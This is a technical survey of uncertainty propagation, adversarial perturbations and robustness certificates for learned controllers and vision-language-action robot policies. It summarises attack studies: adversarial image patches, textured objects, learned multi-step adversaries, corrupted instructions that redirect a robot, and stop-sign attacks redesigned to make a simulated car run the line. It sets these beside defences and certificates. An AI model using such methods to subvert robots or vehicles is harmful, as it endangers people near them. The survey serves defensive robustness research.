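An artificial plant that squares its state at every step, x_{t+1} = x_t², shows where the usual methods fail. Its starting state is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. States between −1 and 1 shrink towards zero, and states outside that range grow without bound. Only 4.6 per cent of starting states are outside the range, but they account for most of the average state after three steps, which is 0.41.

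**Linearisation** approximates the model f by its tangent at the mean μ of the current state. It predicts a next state with mean f(μ) and covariance APAᵀ + Q, where A is the derivative of f at μ, P is the covariance of the current state, and Q is the covariance of the noise. If f(x) = x², the mean is zero and there is no noise, the slope at the mean is zero, so the method predicts with no uncertainty that every later state will be zero. Linearisation works well when the state distribution is narrow enough for the model to be nearly straight across it.

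**Moment matching** computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution after one step through the curved model, then continues with a Gaussian that has those two values. The best-known example is PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011), which uses a Gaussian process, a model that interpolates between data points and gives less certain predictions far from them. On the squaring plant, moment matching gives the correct mean and standard deviation after one step, 0.25 and 0.35. But its Gaussian assigns a 24 per cent probability to negative states, which are impossible after squaring, and the next step starts from this wrong shape. By the third step it predicts a mean of 0.10 instead of 0.41. If a car might pass an obstacle on either side, the method merges the two routes into a single Gaussian centred on the obstacle.

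In the PETS comparison, moment matching with a Gaussian process did slightly better than PETS on the cart-pole task, but it needed too much computation to run on the larger tasks. Moment matching with neural networks was unreliable on the running cheetah task. It also redraws every particle from a new Gaussian at each step, which erases the link between a particle and the network it was following.

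**Sampled trajectories**, as in PETS, need only a model that can be run many times. They make no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but a small sample easily misses rare events. With 20 particles on the squaring plant, there is a 39 per cent chance that none starts outside the range from −1 to 1. In that case, every trajectory shrinks to zero, and the sample gives no sign that the state can grow without bound. About 3,000 particles are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one event that has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The samples also reproduce errors in the networks, whose predicted variance can take any value far from the training data.

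**Mixture approximations** have a guaranteed bound on their distance from the true distribution. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri, 2026) approximates the state's distribution with a weighted sum of Gaussians. At each step, the method finds the peaks of this mixture, places a small grid of points around each peak, and assigns each point the probability that the state is closer to it than to any other point. It then passes the points through the dynamics and adds the noise, which turns each point back into one or more Gaussians.

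Replacing a smooth distribution by points causes an error at every step, and the dynamics can enlarge the errors from earlier steps. The method computes a bound β on the total error in 2-Wasserstein distance, which also limits the risk of collision. If β = 0.1, the chance that the true state differs from its approximate counterpart by more than 1 unit is at most 0.1² = 1 per cent. So if the mixture has a 2 per cent chance of coming within 1 unit of a wall, the real chance of hitting the wall is at most 3 per cent.

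The number of Gaussians required rises steeply with the dimension of the state. For noise of a general shape, halving the approximation error takes about 4 times as many Gaussians in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. The guarantee covers one plan at a time and does not extend to the loop that results from replanning. It also assumes that f and the noise distribution are known and that the noise is independent from step to step. These assumptions are a serious limitation for a learned model, whose error depends on the state.

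In *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025) allow the starting and noise distributions to be uncertain within a given Wasserstein distance, and compute sets of distributions that contain the true one over finite or infinite horizons. An earlier method, in *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (2024), bounds the total variation distance instead. This directly limits the error in the probability of any event, but the paper lists the number of mixture components and the looseness of the bound as open problems.

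### Conformal bounds on whole trajectories

Conformal prediction gives error bounds for a network without assuming anything about its inner workings or the distribution of its errors. An engineer sets aside n transitions that the network did not train on, computes the prediction error for each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 99 per cent coverage, the threshold is the error at position 0.99(n + 1), with the position rounded up to a whole number. If a new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of all the errors is equally likely, it is at or below the threshold with probability at least 99 per cent.

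That guarantee covers only one step. Over 50 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure can be as high as 50 per cent, so the guaranteed probability of a trajectory without failures is only 50 per cent. The actual probability would be 60.5 per cent if the failures were independent, and 99 per cent if they always occurred in the same runs. Conformal prediction does not determine which case applies.

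Nath and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability equally among the steps. To keep a 50-step trajectory within its bounds with 99 per cent probability, each step needs 99.98 per cent coverage, which requires at least 4,999 calibration transitions. With fewer, the threshold is infinite. Another approach is to treat a whole run as one data point and use its largest error as the score. The same guarantee then requires 99 runs of 50 steps, or 4,950 transitions, which is only slightly fewer. But only whole runs have to be exchangeable, which is easier to arrange than exchangeable steps.

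The calibration data has to resemble the conditions the controller will encounter. Suppose a model is accurate except when the gripper touches something, and contact makes up 1 per cent of the calibration data. An error threshold that covers 99 per cent of that data may then cover none of the contact errors. If a new policy spends 30 per cent of its time in contact, the model's errors may exceed the threshold in 30 per cent of steps. A planner can make this worse, because it searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, and some predictions look good only because the model is wrong. The error bounds also influence the plan, and so change the states that the controller visits.

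Nath and colleagues state the exchangeability assumption openly and support it by collecting calibration data from varied starting states and goals. They also keep every plan inside a region that contains most of the calibration data. This rules out unfamiliar states, but the planner can still visit difficult familiar states more often, as in the gripper example.

The planner computes how far errors within the calibrated bounds could push the robot from its plan, and keeps that whole range clear of the forbidden region. A second calibrated network uses the compressed image to classify whether a state is forbidden. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the constraint. In the first task, a gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres while moving a cube, and in the second, a rope had to avoid an obstacle.

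| Planner | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint with error margins | 94.3% | 100% |
| Constraint and calibrated region, no margins | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Constraint only | 25.0% | 77.8% |
| No constraint | 0% | 54.3% |

The margins accounted for most of the difference in safety. On a third task, which limited an arm's joint angle, the planners without margins also stayed safe in every run.

### Robust planning with bounds computed along the plan

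Nath's guarantee also assumes that linearizing the network introduces no error. To calculate how errors spread, the planner replaces the network with a linear approximation at each point of the plan, and the theorem treats this approximation as exact. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that computes a bound on the approximation error during planning, for states near the current plan.

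Linearization error matters because it grows with the deviation that the linear model is used to bound. For example, linearizing the loop x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + x_t² + w_t at zero drops the x_t² term, which is tiny near zero. If the disturbance w_t is at most 0.002, the deviation stays within 0.020 under the linear equation and within 0.028 under the full equation. If w_t can reach 0.003, the linear equation gives a limit of 0.030, but a constant disturbance of 0.003 makes the full loop diverge.

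For a neural network, the planner draws a box around each planned state and action. A verification method called CROWN finds two linear functions that enclose the network's output everywhere in the box, and subtracting the network's tangent from them bounds the error of the tangent approximation. The planner then widens its "tube", the set of states the robot might occupy around the plan, to allow for this error. A wider tube needs larger boxes, which give larger error bounds, so the planner repeats the calculation while adjusting both the route and the feedback. Because the error bounds are differentiable, the planner can also steer the route towards states where the network is closer to linear.

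The error range can be asymmetric about zero. The tangent to x² at x = 1 never lies above the curve, and within 0.1 of that point the error is between 0 and 0.01. A symmetric range would have to run from −0.01 to 0.01, which is twice as wide. In Fang and colleagues' test with a neural network, symmetric ranges made the tubes 25 per cent larger.

That test used a learned model of a robot pushing a T-shaped block, with five state variables. With the error bounds, every simulated run stayed inside the tube. When the tube was computed without them, some runs left it, so it was not a reliable bound. Including the error bounds roughly doubled the tube's width, and a penalty on linearisation error reduced that width by 8 per cent. One planning iteration took 762 milliseconds, which fits within the task's one-second time step but would be far too slow for the lane-keeping car.

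The method's most impressive results come from plants described by ordinary equations, so they do not show that planning with a neural model scales equally well. It planned for a satellite with seven state variables at 67 iterations per second, and the error bounds widened the tubes by only 4 per cent. It also handled 14 coupled quadrotors with 168 state variables in total, and a single quadrotor over a horizon of 7,500 steps.

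Fang and colleagues also note that their method does not account for learning error, the mismatch between the network and the real plant. Their tubes enclose the states the learned model could reach under bounded disturbances. Nath's calibrated bounds cover the mismatch but not the linearisation error, so the two methods complement each other, and Fang and colleagues suggest combining them. A combined guarantee would still hold only with the chosen probability, and only if the calibration data matched the states reached under the new controller.

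## Adversarial perturbations that act over many steps

Robust planning allows for the worst sequence of disturbances within some limit, and an adversary tries to find that sequence. Suppose that at each step t the adversary adds a perturbation η_t to what the policy observes. Without other disturbances, the plant then follows

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t + η_t)), with |η_t| ≤ b

where b is the budget for each step. The adversary's problem is to choose all of η_0, …, η_{T−1} so that the total reward over the run is as low as possible. A simpler method takes each step separately and picks the η_t that changes the current action most. In terms of the error recursion, it maximises every action error ε_t but ignores the matrices A that multiply the error afterwards.

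### Why a small early push can cost more than a large late one

In the earlier loop with growth factor 1.05, a push of 0.1 at the first of 50 steps ends up larger than a push of 1.0 at the last. With a growth factor of 0.9, the early push has almost vanished by the end. But if every step has a penalty proportional to the gap, the early push adds about ten times as much to the total penalty as an equal push at the last step, because it is penalized at every step while it fades.

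Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalise this trade-off as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the policy picks an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In the adversarial version, the plant is in its true state s, but the policy sees a false state ŝ, which the adversary picks from a set B(s) of allowed neighbours. The lowest expected total reward that the adversary can force from s is

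V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[R + γV(s′)]

R is the immediate reward when the policy acts on ŝ, s′ is the next true state, and γ discounts later rewards. The strongest adversary therefore weighs immediate damage against the value of the next state.

Suppose the adversary can either make a car swerve, which reduces the reward by 3 at once and has no later effect, or nudge it into a lane where it loses 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the nudge reduces the discounted return by 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 over a long run, three times as much as the swerve. If only three steps remain, the nudge reduces it by 2.4, so the swerve is worse. A method that maximises the action error would produce the swerve in both cases.

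Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that ignore the future "myopic" and prove that several common heuristics can miss the strongest adversary. The earliest attacks on learned policies were myopic in this sense. They aimed for large damage at the current time, and later methods added estimates of future value (*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

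Keeping the change in the action small at each step limits the total loss of reward, but only weakly. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues bounds the loss by a constant times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in the true and perturbed states. For a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800. The total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if that distance is below about 0.005.

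The loss doesn't require a flawed network either. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a table instead of a network to compute an optimal policy for a small grid with a target and some traps. An adversary that could misreport the agent's position by one cell made the agent hit a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembered past observations and actions earned almost the full reward against the same adversary.

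### How much damage looking ahead adds

For a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process whose rewards are the policy's losses, so a program can learn a strong adversary by trial and error. In the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues did this for simulated walking and running bodies and compared the result with weaker perturbations of the same maximum size. These are average rewards over 50 runs:

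| Body | No perturbation | Random noise | Largest action change at each step | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| Cheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

The negative rewards mean that the ant and the cheetah moved backwards. The comparison somewhat favours the learned adversary, because its column gives the most damaging result from several training settings. Another method in the same tests chose each perturbation using an estimate of future reward, without learning a strategy for the whole run. It accounted for more than half the difference between the last two columns on every body, so even a rough estimate of future reward adds a lot of damage.

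A policy that withstands per-step attacks can still be vulnerable to a learned adversary. One policy for a simulated ant, trained so that small changes in its observations hardly change its actions, earned a reward of 4,292 undisturbed and 4,662 under the per-step attack, but only 2,511 under the learned adversary.

### Perturbing the first or the second half of a run

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, varied the timing directly. They perturbed the camera images of agents that learn a world model and keep a running memory of past images. The score is the average task performance over several perturbation sizes, with 1 as the maximum. Averaged over five types of targeted perturbation and four simulated tasks, two of the agents scored as follows:

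| Perturbed images | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the run | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the run | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second image | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth image | 0.93 | 0.90 |

If a perturbation lowered the reward only while it was present, the two halves would give similar scores in any task where reward accrues evenly over time. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that stay in the agent's memory. But the body is also in a worse physical position when the perturbation stops, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

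The last two rows show that the damage is not proportional to the number of perturbed images. With three clean images between perturbed ones, the agents mostly recovered in time.

### Immediate and lasting effects

A perturbation causes wrong actions while it is present, and those actions change the physical state. That change remains when the perturbation stops. In the error recursion, stopping the perturbation sets the later ε's to zero but leaves the current gap, which then shrinks or grows according to the loop's growth factor.

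The same happens with ordinary faults. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They locked one joint of a simulated arm for a number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task, even though the arm was working normally again.

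Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, asked whether an optimised perturbation leaves the robot in a worse state than an ordinary error of the same size. They placed a small adversarial patch in the images from both cameras of a simulated arm. The arm was controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that outputs actions in chunks of eight, at 20 actions per second, so each chunk lasts 0.4 seconds. They used two sets of ten manipulation tasks, LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal, with 100 matched runs per set.

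With the adversarial patch present throughout, success fell from 91 to 9 per cent on LIBERO-Long and from 94 to 20 per cent on LIBERO-Goal. With a random patch of the same size, success was 80 and 95 per cent, respectively. These figures combine the patch's immediate and lasting effects.

To isolate the lasting effect, Wu and colleagues saved the state at the end of a chunk, removed the patch and let the unchanged policy continue with the steps that remained. They compared this with runs that had reached the same point under four other conditions:

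- no perturbation
- a patch with random content, to test whether covering part of the image explains the result
- an error of the same average size as the patch caused, added to each action in a new random direction at every chunk
- an error of the same size in one random direction, which stayed fixed for the whole run

This requires an exact restart, but the standard simulator snapshot left out the gripper's internal command, the camera observation at the moment of saving, and some variables for the position and appearance of fixtures. The missing gripper command alone could change the first resumed action by 0.148 on the normalised scale. Wu and colleagues added these quantities and checked that a restored run repeated the original actions and outcome exactly.

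They counted time from the onset of the effect, which they defined as the first of two successive chunks in which the patch changed the action more than a random patch normally does. On LIBERO-Long, these shares of runs succeeded after the perturbation stopped:

| Chunks after onset | Adversarial patch | Equal error, fixed direction | Equal error, new directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
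| 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

After five chunks, or two seconds, the patch had reduced later success by 50.7 percentage points more than the fixed-direction error had (95 per cent confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3, 69 matched runs). All the undisturbed runs in the comparison succeeded, so a lack of remaining time doesn't explain the drop. On LIBERO-Goal, success after five chunks was 39.3 per cent with the patch, 85.4 per cent with the fixed direction and 93.3 per cent with new directions. The patch did more lasting damage than the fixed-direction error on all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks.

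The matching isn't perfect. Wu and colleagues set the size of the added errors before the simulator clipped the actions to the robot's limits, so the errors the robot carried out may have been smaller. This seems unlikely to explain a difference of 50 points.

They repeated part of the study with the original OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time. Five chunk-lengths after onset, it succeeded in 3.0 per cent of runs after the adversarial patch and 42.4 per cent after the random one. This test had only 33 matched runs and omitted the equal-error controls. The two policies also share an underlying network, so the result is weak evidence about other designs.

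The patch existed only as pixels at a fixed place in the image. A printed patch's apparent size, angle and lighting would change as the cameras moved. The study also covers only one type of patch and does not include tests on a real robot.

### Drift under a continuous perturbation

Other studies from 2026 keep the perturbation in place for the whole run. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) tested three world-action models, which learn to predict future images along with robot actions. One of them doesn't explicitly predict the future when it runs. The perturbation changed each pixel by at most about 8 of 255 brightness levels and was chosen to change the next action chunk as much as possible. Because this is a per-step attack, an adversary that planned ahead might do more damage.

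The tests used 40 LIBERO tasks and 50 tasks from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, with 20 runs of each task. Success rates were:

| Model | LIBERO, undisturbed | LIBERO, attacked | RoboTwin, undisturbed | RoboTwin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs actions only | 96.5% | 43.1% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Predicts future and actions jointly | 98.1% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| Predicts the future, then the actions | 98.4% | 66.1% | 92.9% | 75.4% |

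Random noise with the same limit lowered the LIBERO success rates of the second and third models to 71.0 and 75.2 per cent. It accounts for nearly three quarters of the drop that the adversarial perturbations caused in each model, although Li and colleagues describe random noise as much weaker. Most of the drop therefore came from general sensitivity to noise, and the rest from the choice of perturbation.

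BadWAM also records how far the perturbation shifts the action chunk each time the policy replans. The shifts continued throughout the runs, and their running total was much larger in failed runs than in successful ones. In one example, the robot followed a plausible plan, then drifted, knocked over objects and failed to grasp the second item. This is consistent with errors building up gradually, but the running total can only rise, because it sums the sizes of the action errors ε_t. It doesn't show how far the robot's state had moved from an undisturbed run, or whether the loop amplified that difference.

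Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, measured the robot's path. They placed a textured 3-centimetre-radius sphere in the workspace of robots controlled by two vision-language-action models, Pi0 and RDT, and ran 13 RoboTwin tasks with ten random seeds each. Averaged over the tasks, Pi0's success rate fell from 76.7 to 36.8 per cent in simple scenes and from 35.7 to 1.8 per cent in cluttered ones. RDT's fell from 59.5 to 27.2 per cent in simple scenes and from 33.2 to 2.0 per cent in cluttered ones.

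The average distance from the undisturbed path was 19 to 27 per cent of the straight-line distance between that path's start and end, or about 8 to 11 centimetres for a 40-centimetre movement. The undisturbed path was for an empty workspace, so any unfamiliar object may have caused part of the deviation. On a real two-armed robot, the sphere lowered the success rate over five tasks from 60.2 to 28.4 per cent for Pi0 and from 43.2 to 17.6 per cent for RDT.

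A patch can also do damage if its designer sees only the start of a run. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, finalized a patch after at most 40 images and left it in place for the rest of the run. Its immediate effect, measured at the first image with the patch, was usually to change the intended direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees. Earlier types of patch often caused only brief deviations that the robot corrected, while the new patch kept pulling it off course.

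With a patch based on 30 images, OpenVLA failed in 73 to 91 per cent of simulated runs, depending on the task set, with 1,000 runs per set. These figures come without undisturbed failure rates, so they don't show how many of the failures the patch caused. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the original OpenVLA failed in 46 per cent of LIBERO-Long runs even when undisturbed. The evidence from a real arm is clearer. A printed patch lowered success from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 runs per condition.

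An attacker can also perturb the instruction. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that slightly corrupting the word for the destination can make a robot carry out a different task from start to finish. Errors don't need to accumulate in this case, because the robot competently performs the wrong task.

### Why equal errors do unequal damage

Average error doesn't measure direction. In the earlier example, the same constant error led to a gap about 100 times as large when the growth factor was 1.05 as when it was 0.5, and a single loop can have both factors in different directions. The arm's action in these tests consists of seven numbers, and in seven dimensions an error of length 1 in a random direction has a typical component of only 0.38 along any particular direction. If only a few directions are harmful, most of a random error therefore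 lies in harmless ones.

This probably explains part of the difference in the patch-removal study. The patch's errors in successive chunks pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity on LIBERO-Long equivalent to an angle of about 36 degrees. The fixed-direction error was even more persistent but did far less damage, so persistence alone doesn't explain the patch's effect. The patch's errors may follow a harmful direction as the task changes, but Wu and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

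The sphere experiments also show that a larger deviation can come with a smaller drop in success. When Yang, Liu and colleagues optimised the texture only to push RDT off its path, the deviation in simple scenes was 0.16 and success fell by 11.4 points. When they optimised it only to make tasks fail, the deviation was half as large, at 0.08, but success fell by 14.8 points.

The timing of a perturbation matters because tasks differ in how much chance the robot has to correct errors. Wang and colleagues found short, tightly constrained movements harder to disrupt, since the robot could correct small deviations before the movement ended. A one-centimetre error also matters less while the arm crosses empty space than when the gripper closes.

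Contact with objects can turn a small error into a lasting change, for instance when the arm knocks over a bottle. On LIBERO-Long, the arm spent an average of 8.9 steps in contact with the scene under the adversarial patch, 3.9 under the random patch and 0.5 with no patch. But contact can't be the whole explanation, because on LIBERO-Goal there was hardly any contact under any condition and the adversarial patch did nearly as much lasting damage.

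### Defences that react late

Even a detector that finds and removes a patch perfectly can act too late. In the patch-removal study, perfect removal two seconds after onset would have saved only 36.2 per cent of the LIBERO-Long runs. Detectors often wait for a second alarm to avoid false ones, but waiting until two chunks after onset instead of one lowered later success by about 6 points on LIBERO-Long and 18 points on LIBERO-Goal.

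Wu and colleagues also tested a recovery adapter, a small module added to the network and trained on states that the patch had led to. The adapter learns to take the patched image and output the action that the original policy would choose from the clean one. The test used different patches from those in training and kept them visible. On LIBERO-Long, with 26 eligible runs, success was 7.7 per cent without the adapter, 47.4 per cent when it took over one chunk after onset, and 20.5 per cent when it took over after five. On LIBERO-Goal, success fell from 88.1 per cent with the one-chunk delay to 39.3 per cent with the five-chunk delay.

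The adapter's special training data made no clear difference. Ordinary training on expert images with patches added reached 48.7 per cent after one chunk and 21.8 per cent after five. The delay mattered much more than the choice between these training methods.

Some monitors for world-action models check whether the predicted future looks plausible. Li and colleagues show a possible weakness in this check. Their attack could do almost as much damage while changing the predicted future less, though only by about 7 per cent, and they did not test it against a working monitor. A better check might compare the robot's actual movement with the movement its actions should have caused.

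A late defence also has to deal with the state the robot is already in. In the patch-removal study, every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace. The robot might therefore have recovered in some of these runs if it had been given more time or had first moved back to a familiar position. Wu and colleagues tested neither option. Jo and colleagues instead corrected the actions while a joint was still locked, to keep the arm near its normal path. This raised one policy's average success from 48.4 to 55.2 per cent, still far below the 96.6 per cent it achieved without a fault.

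## Why tests of the network alone do not predict the loop

Two networks can have the same worst error in a component test and behave very differently in the loop. In one example, the plant is x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t, and an expert applies u_t = −0.6x_t, which halves any deviation at every step. The test covers states from −0.1 to 0.1. An "offset network" outputs the expert's action plus 0.06, and a "zero network" always outputs 0. Both have a worst test error of 0.06, which the zero network reaches at the edges of the range.

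Starting from x = 0.1, the loop with the offset network settles at x = 0.12. The zero network provides no feedback, so the deviation grows by 10 per cent per step and reaches about 11.7 after 50 steps.

Average errors are even more misleading here. When the test states are spread evenly across the range, the zero network's average error is 0.03, half the offset network's. On a 50-step recording of the expert starting at 0.1, the zero network's average error is 0.0024, 25 times smaller than the offset network's. The expert quickly brings the state close to zero, where doing nothing is almost correct, so the recording contains hardly any states where feedback matters.

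### What a component test leaves out

A component test fixes the states in advance, but in the loop the states depend on the network's earlier actions. When the deviation under the zero network has grown to 11.7, the network's action is wrong by 7.0, more than a hundred times its worst test error. The same problem affects the imitation bounds discussed earlier, since they start from errors on the expert's states.

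The test also does not measure the order of the errors. If the offset network's error kept the same size but changed sign at every step, the deviation would settle at a size of 0.04 instead of 0.12.

Tests of the network alone also leave out the plant. If the plant multiplied deviations by 1.55 instead of 1.1, the state would settle at 1.2 with the same offset network, ten times as far from zero, but the network's test results would be the same.

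Most systems have software between the network and the plant, such as trackers, planners and filters. This software can absorb an error that looks serious in a test of the network alone. It can also prolong the effect of a brief error. For example, if a tracker needs several detections in a row before it registers an object, one missed detection can restart the count.

### Attacks that hid a stop sign from the detector but did not affect the car

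In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied printed patterns that make a detector miss a stop sign. They tested five pairings of a published attack with a detector. For each pairing, they printed a full-size sign, placed it at the roadside and filmed it from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often the detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

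A simulated car then approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour while the simulation randomly deleted detections at the measured rates. The rest of the software resembled a real car's, with a tracker based on a Kalman filter, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot.

The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 per cent against its detector, but none of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line. The patterns fooled the detectors mainly at long range. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. The tracker was therefore already tracking the sign by the time the car had to brake.

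The 71.2 per cent figure also overstates the pattern's effect on the detector. It is the simple average over the nine ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres this detector, YOLO v2, never found an unmodified sign either. Calculated the same way, the "success rate" for an unmodified sign is 66.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to take the whole system into account. Earlier designers had optimised their patterns equally for small and large images of the sign. But a car approaching at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small, with the number of frames at each size proportional to 1/size². The redesign uses this distribution and concentrates on the distances at which a missed detection can still affect whether the car stops in time.

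| Detector | Attack | Missed, all distances | Missed, critical distances | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | Original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | Original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph (after a further adjustment), 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

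The table includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unmodified sign. On average, the redesign raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points. A small change in the component score could accompany a very large change in behaviour. When the YOLO v2 attack used the new size distribution but not the restricted distances, its overall success rate rose from 71.2 to 74.2 per cent, while the violation rate rose from 0 to 90 per cent.

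The original attacks are harmful in some systems. With gentler braking at 35 miles per hour, the original YOLO v5 attack caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 per cent with another. An existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47 per cent of runs, which rose to 82 per cent after a redesign. The result of zero violations therefore applies to one type of object and one set of tracker and brake settings.

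Each violation rate comes from only ten runs per speed. Deleting detections at random may also make the attacks look weaker than they are, because a tracker drops an object only after several misses in a row. If a detector misses 60 per cent of frames independently, the chance that it misses the next six frames is 4.7 per cent. On a real road, misses probably cluster, as camera errors usually do, which would make six in a row more likely.

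Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite this stop-sign result as a reason to test on real hardware. They ran ten 13-second trials of each attack on a small camera-guided robot car. One attack, which discarded camera frames, cut the frame rate by 75 per cent but changed the steering by only 0.08 on the controller's scale, compared with 0.02 in normal driving. A component test can't detect this attack, because the network's output for each image stays the same.

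An attack that recomputed its perturbation in ten steps changed the steering by 0.42. It also cut the frame rate by 68.5 per cent because it ran on the car's own processor. An attacker with a separate computer would not cause that slowdown. Nguyen and colleagues measured steering commands and timing but not lane departures or collisions, so their study doesn't show which attacks would have been dangerous.

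### What a per-step robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change a network's output for a given input. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) computes such certificates for policies that choose from a list of actions, using a network that estimates each action's future reward. The method runs the network on many copies of the observation, each with different Gaussian noise added, then averages the estimates for each action and picks the action with the highest average. These averages change slowly with the observation, so a small perturbation can't change the choice when the best action's average is well above the others.

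The certified radius, the perturbation size up to which the action can't change, is

r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and q₁ and q₂ are the averaged estimates for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius is 0.029.

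The certificate doesn't show that the action is good. The zero network from the opening example would pass any such test because no perturbation can change its output, but its loop still diverges.

Certifying the network's action at most steps does not guarantee the whole run. In a deterministic environment, the run stays the same if the perturbation at every step is below the smallest certified radius along it. If the radius is 0.03 at 99 steps and 0.001 at one, a perturbation of 0.002 may change the action at that one step. If it does, the plant moves to a different state, and the remaining certificates apply to states that the run may never visit.

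A changed action may also do no harm. In the video game Pong, an action matters much more when the ball is approaching the paddle than when it is moving away. A per-step certificate counts a change in either situation as a failure. For continuous actions such as steering angles, even a tiny perturbation usually changes the action slightly, so it is rarely possible to prove that the action stays exactly the same. It is possible to bound the size of the change, but the effect of that change depends on the loop.

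### Certificates for a whole run

Wu and colleagues certify the total reward by following every run that the adversary could cause. At each state, they use the certified radii to list the actions that a perturbation of a given size could produce. They simulate each action, repeat the process at the resulting states, and take the lowest total reward found. This method covers the whole loop because it includes the plant's response to every altered action.

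The search needs a deterministic environment and a short list of actions. It can become very large, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million runs. On the game Freeway, the guaranteed reward often equalled the reward under an actual attack, and in those cases no higher guarantee was possible. On Pong, the search gave a useful guarantee only for small perturbations.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every observation, both in training and in use. They limit the adversary's total budget B, defined as the square root of the sum of all squared perturbation sizes in the run. The adversary can divide this budget between the steps as it likes. If the policy reaches a given total reward with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under attack it does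 so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

With p = 0.95, the guarantee is 74 per cent for a budget of σ and 36 per cent for a budget of 2σ. The guarantee concerns only the total reward, so some actions may change.

The formula is the same as for a single image, but the usual proof fails for a loop. That proof compares two Gaussian distributions of noisy inputs, one centred on the true input and the other on the perturbed input. The distributions have the same shape, so their overlap depends only on the distance between their centres.

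In a loop, the adversary can observe the policy's action, infer something about the noise in the last observation, and choose the next perturbation accordingly. For example, it could push the second observation up if the first noise value was positive and down if it was negative. If we plot the noisy observations from both steps together as a cloud of points, half of the points move up and the other half move down. The cloud is no longer a shifted copy of the original, so the static proof does not apply.

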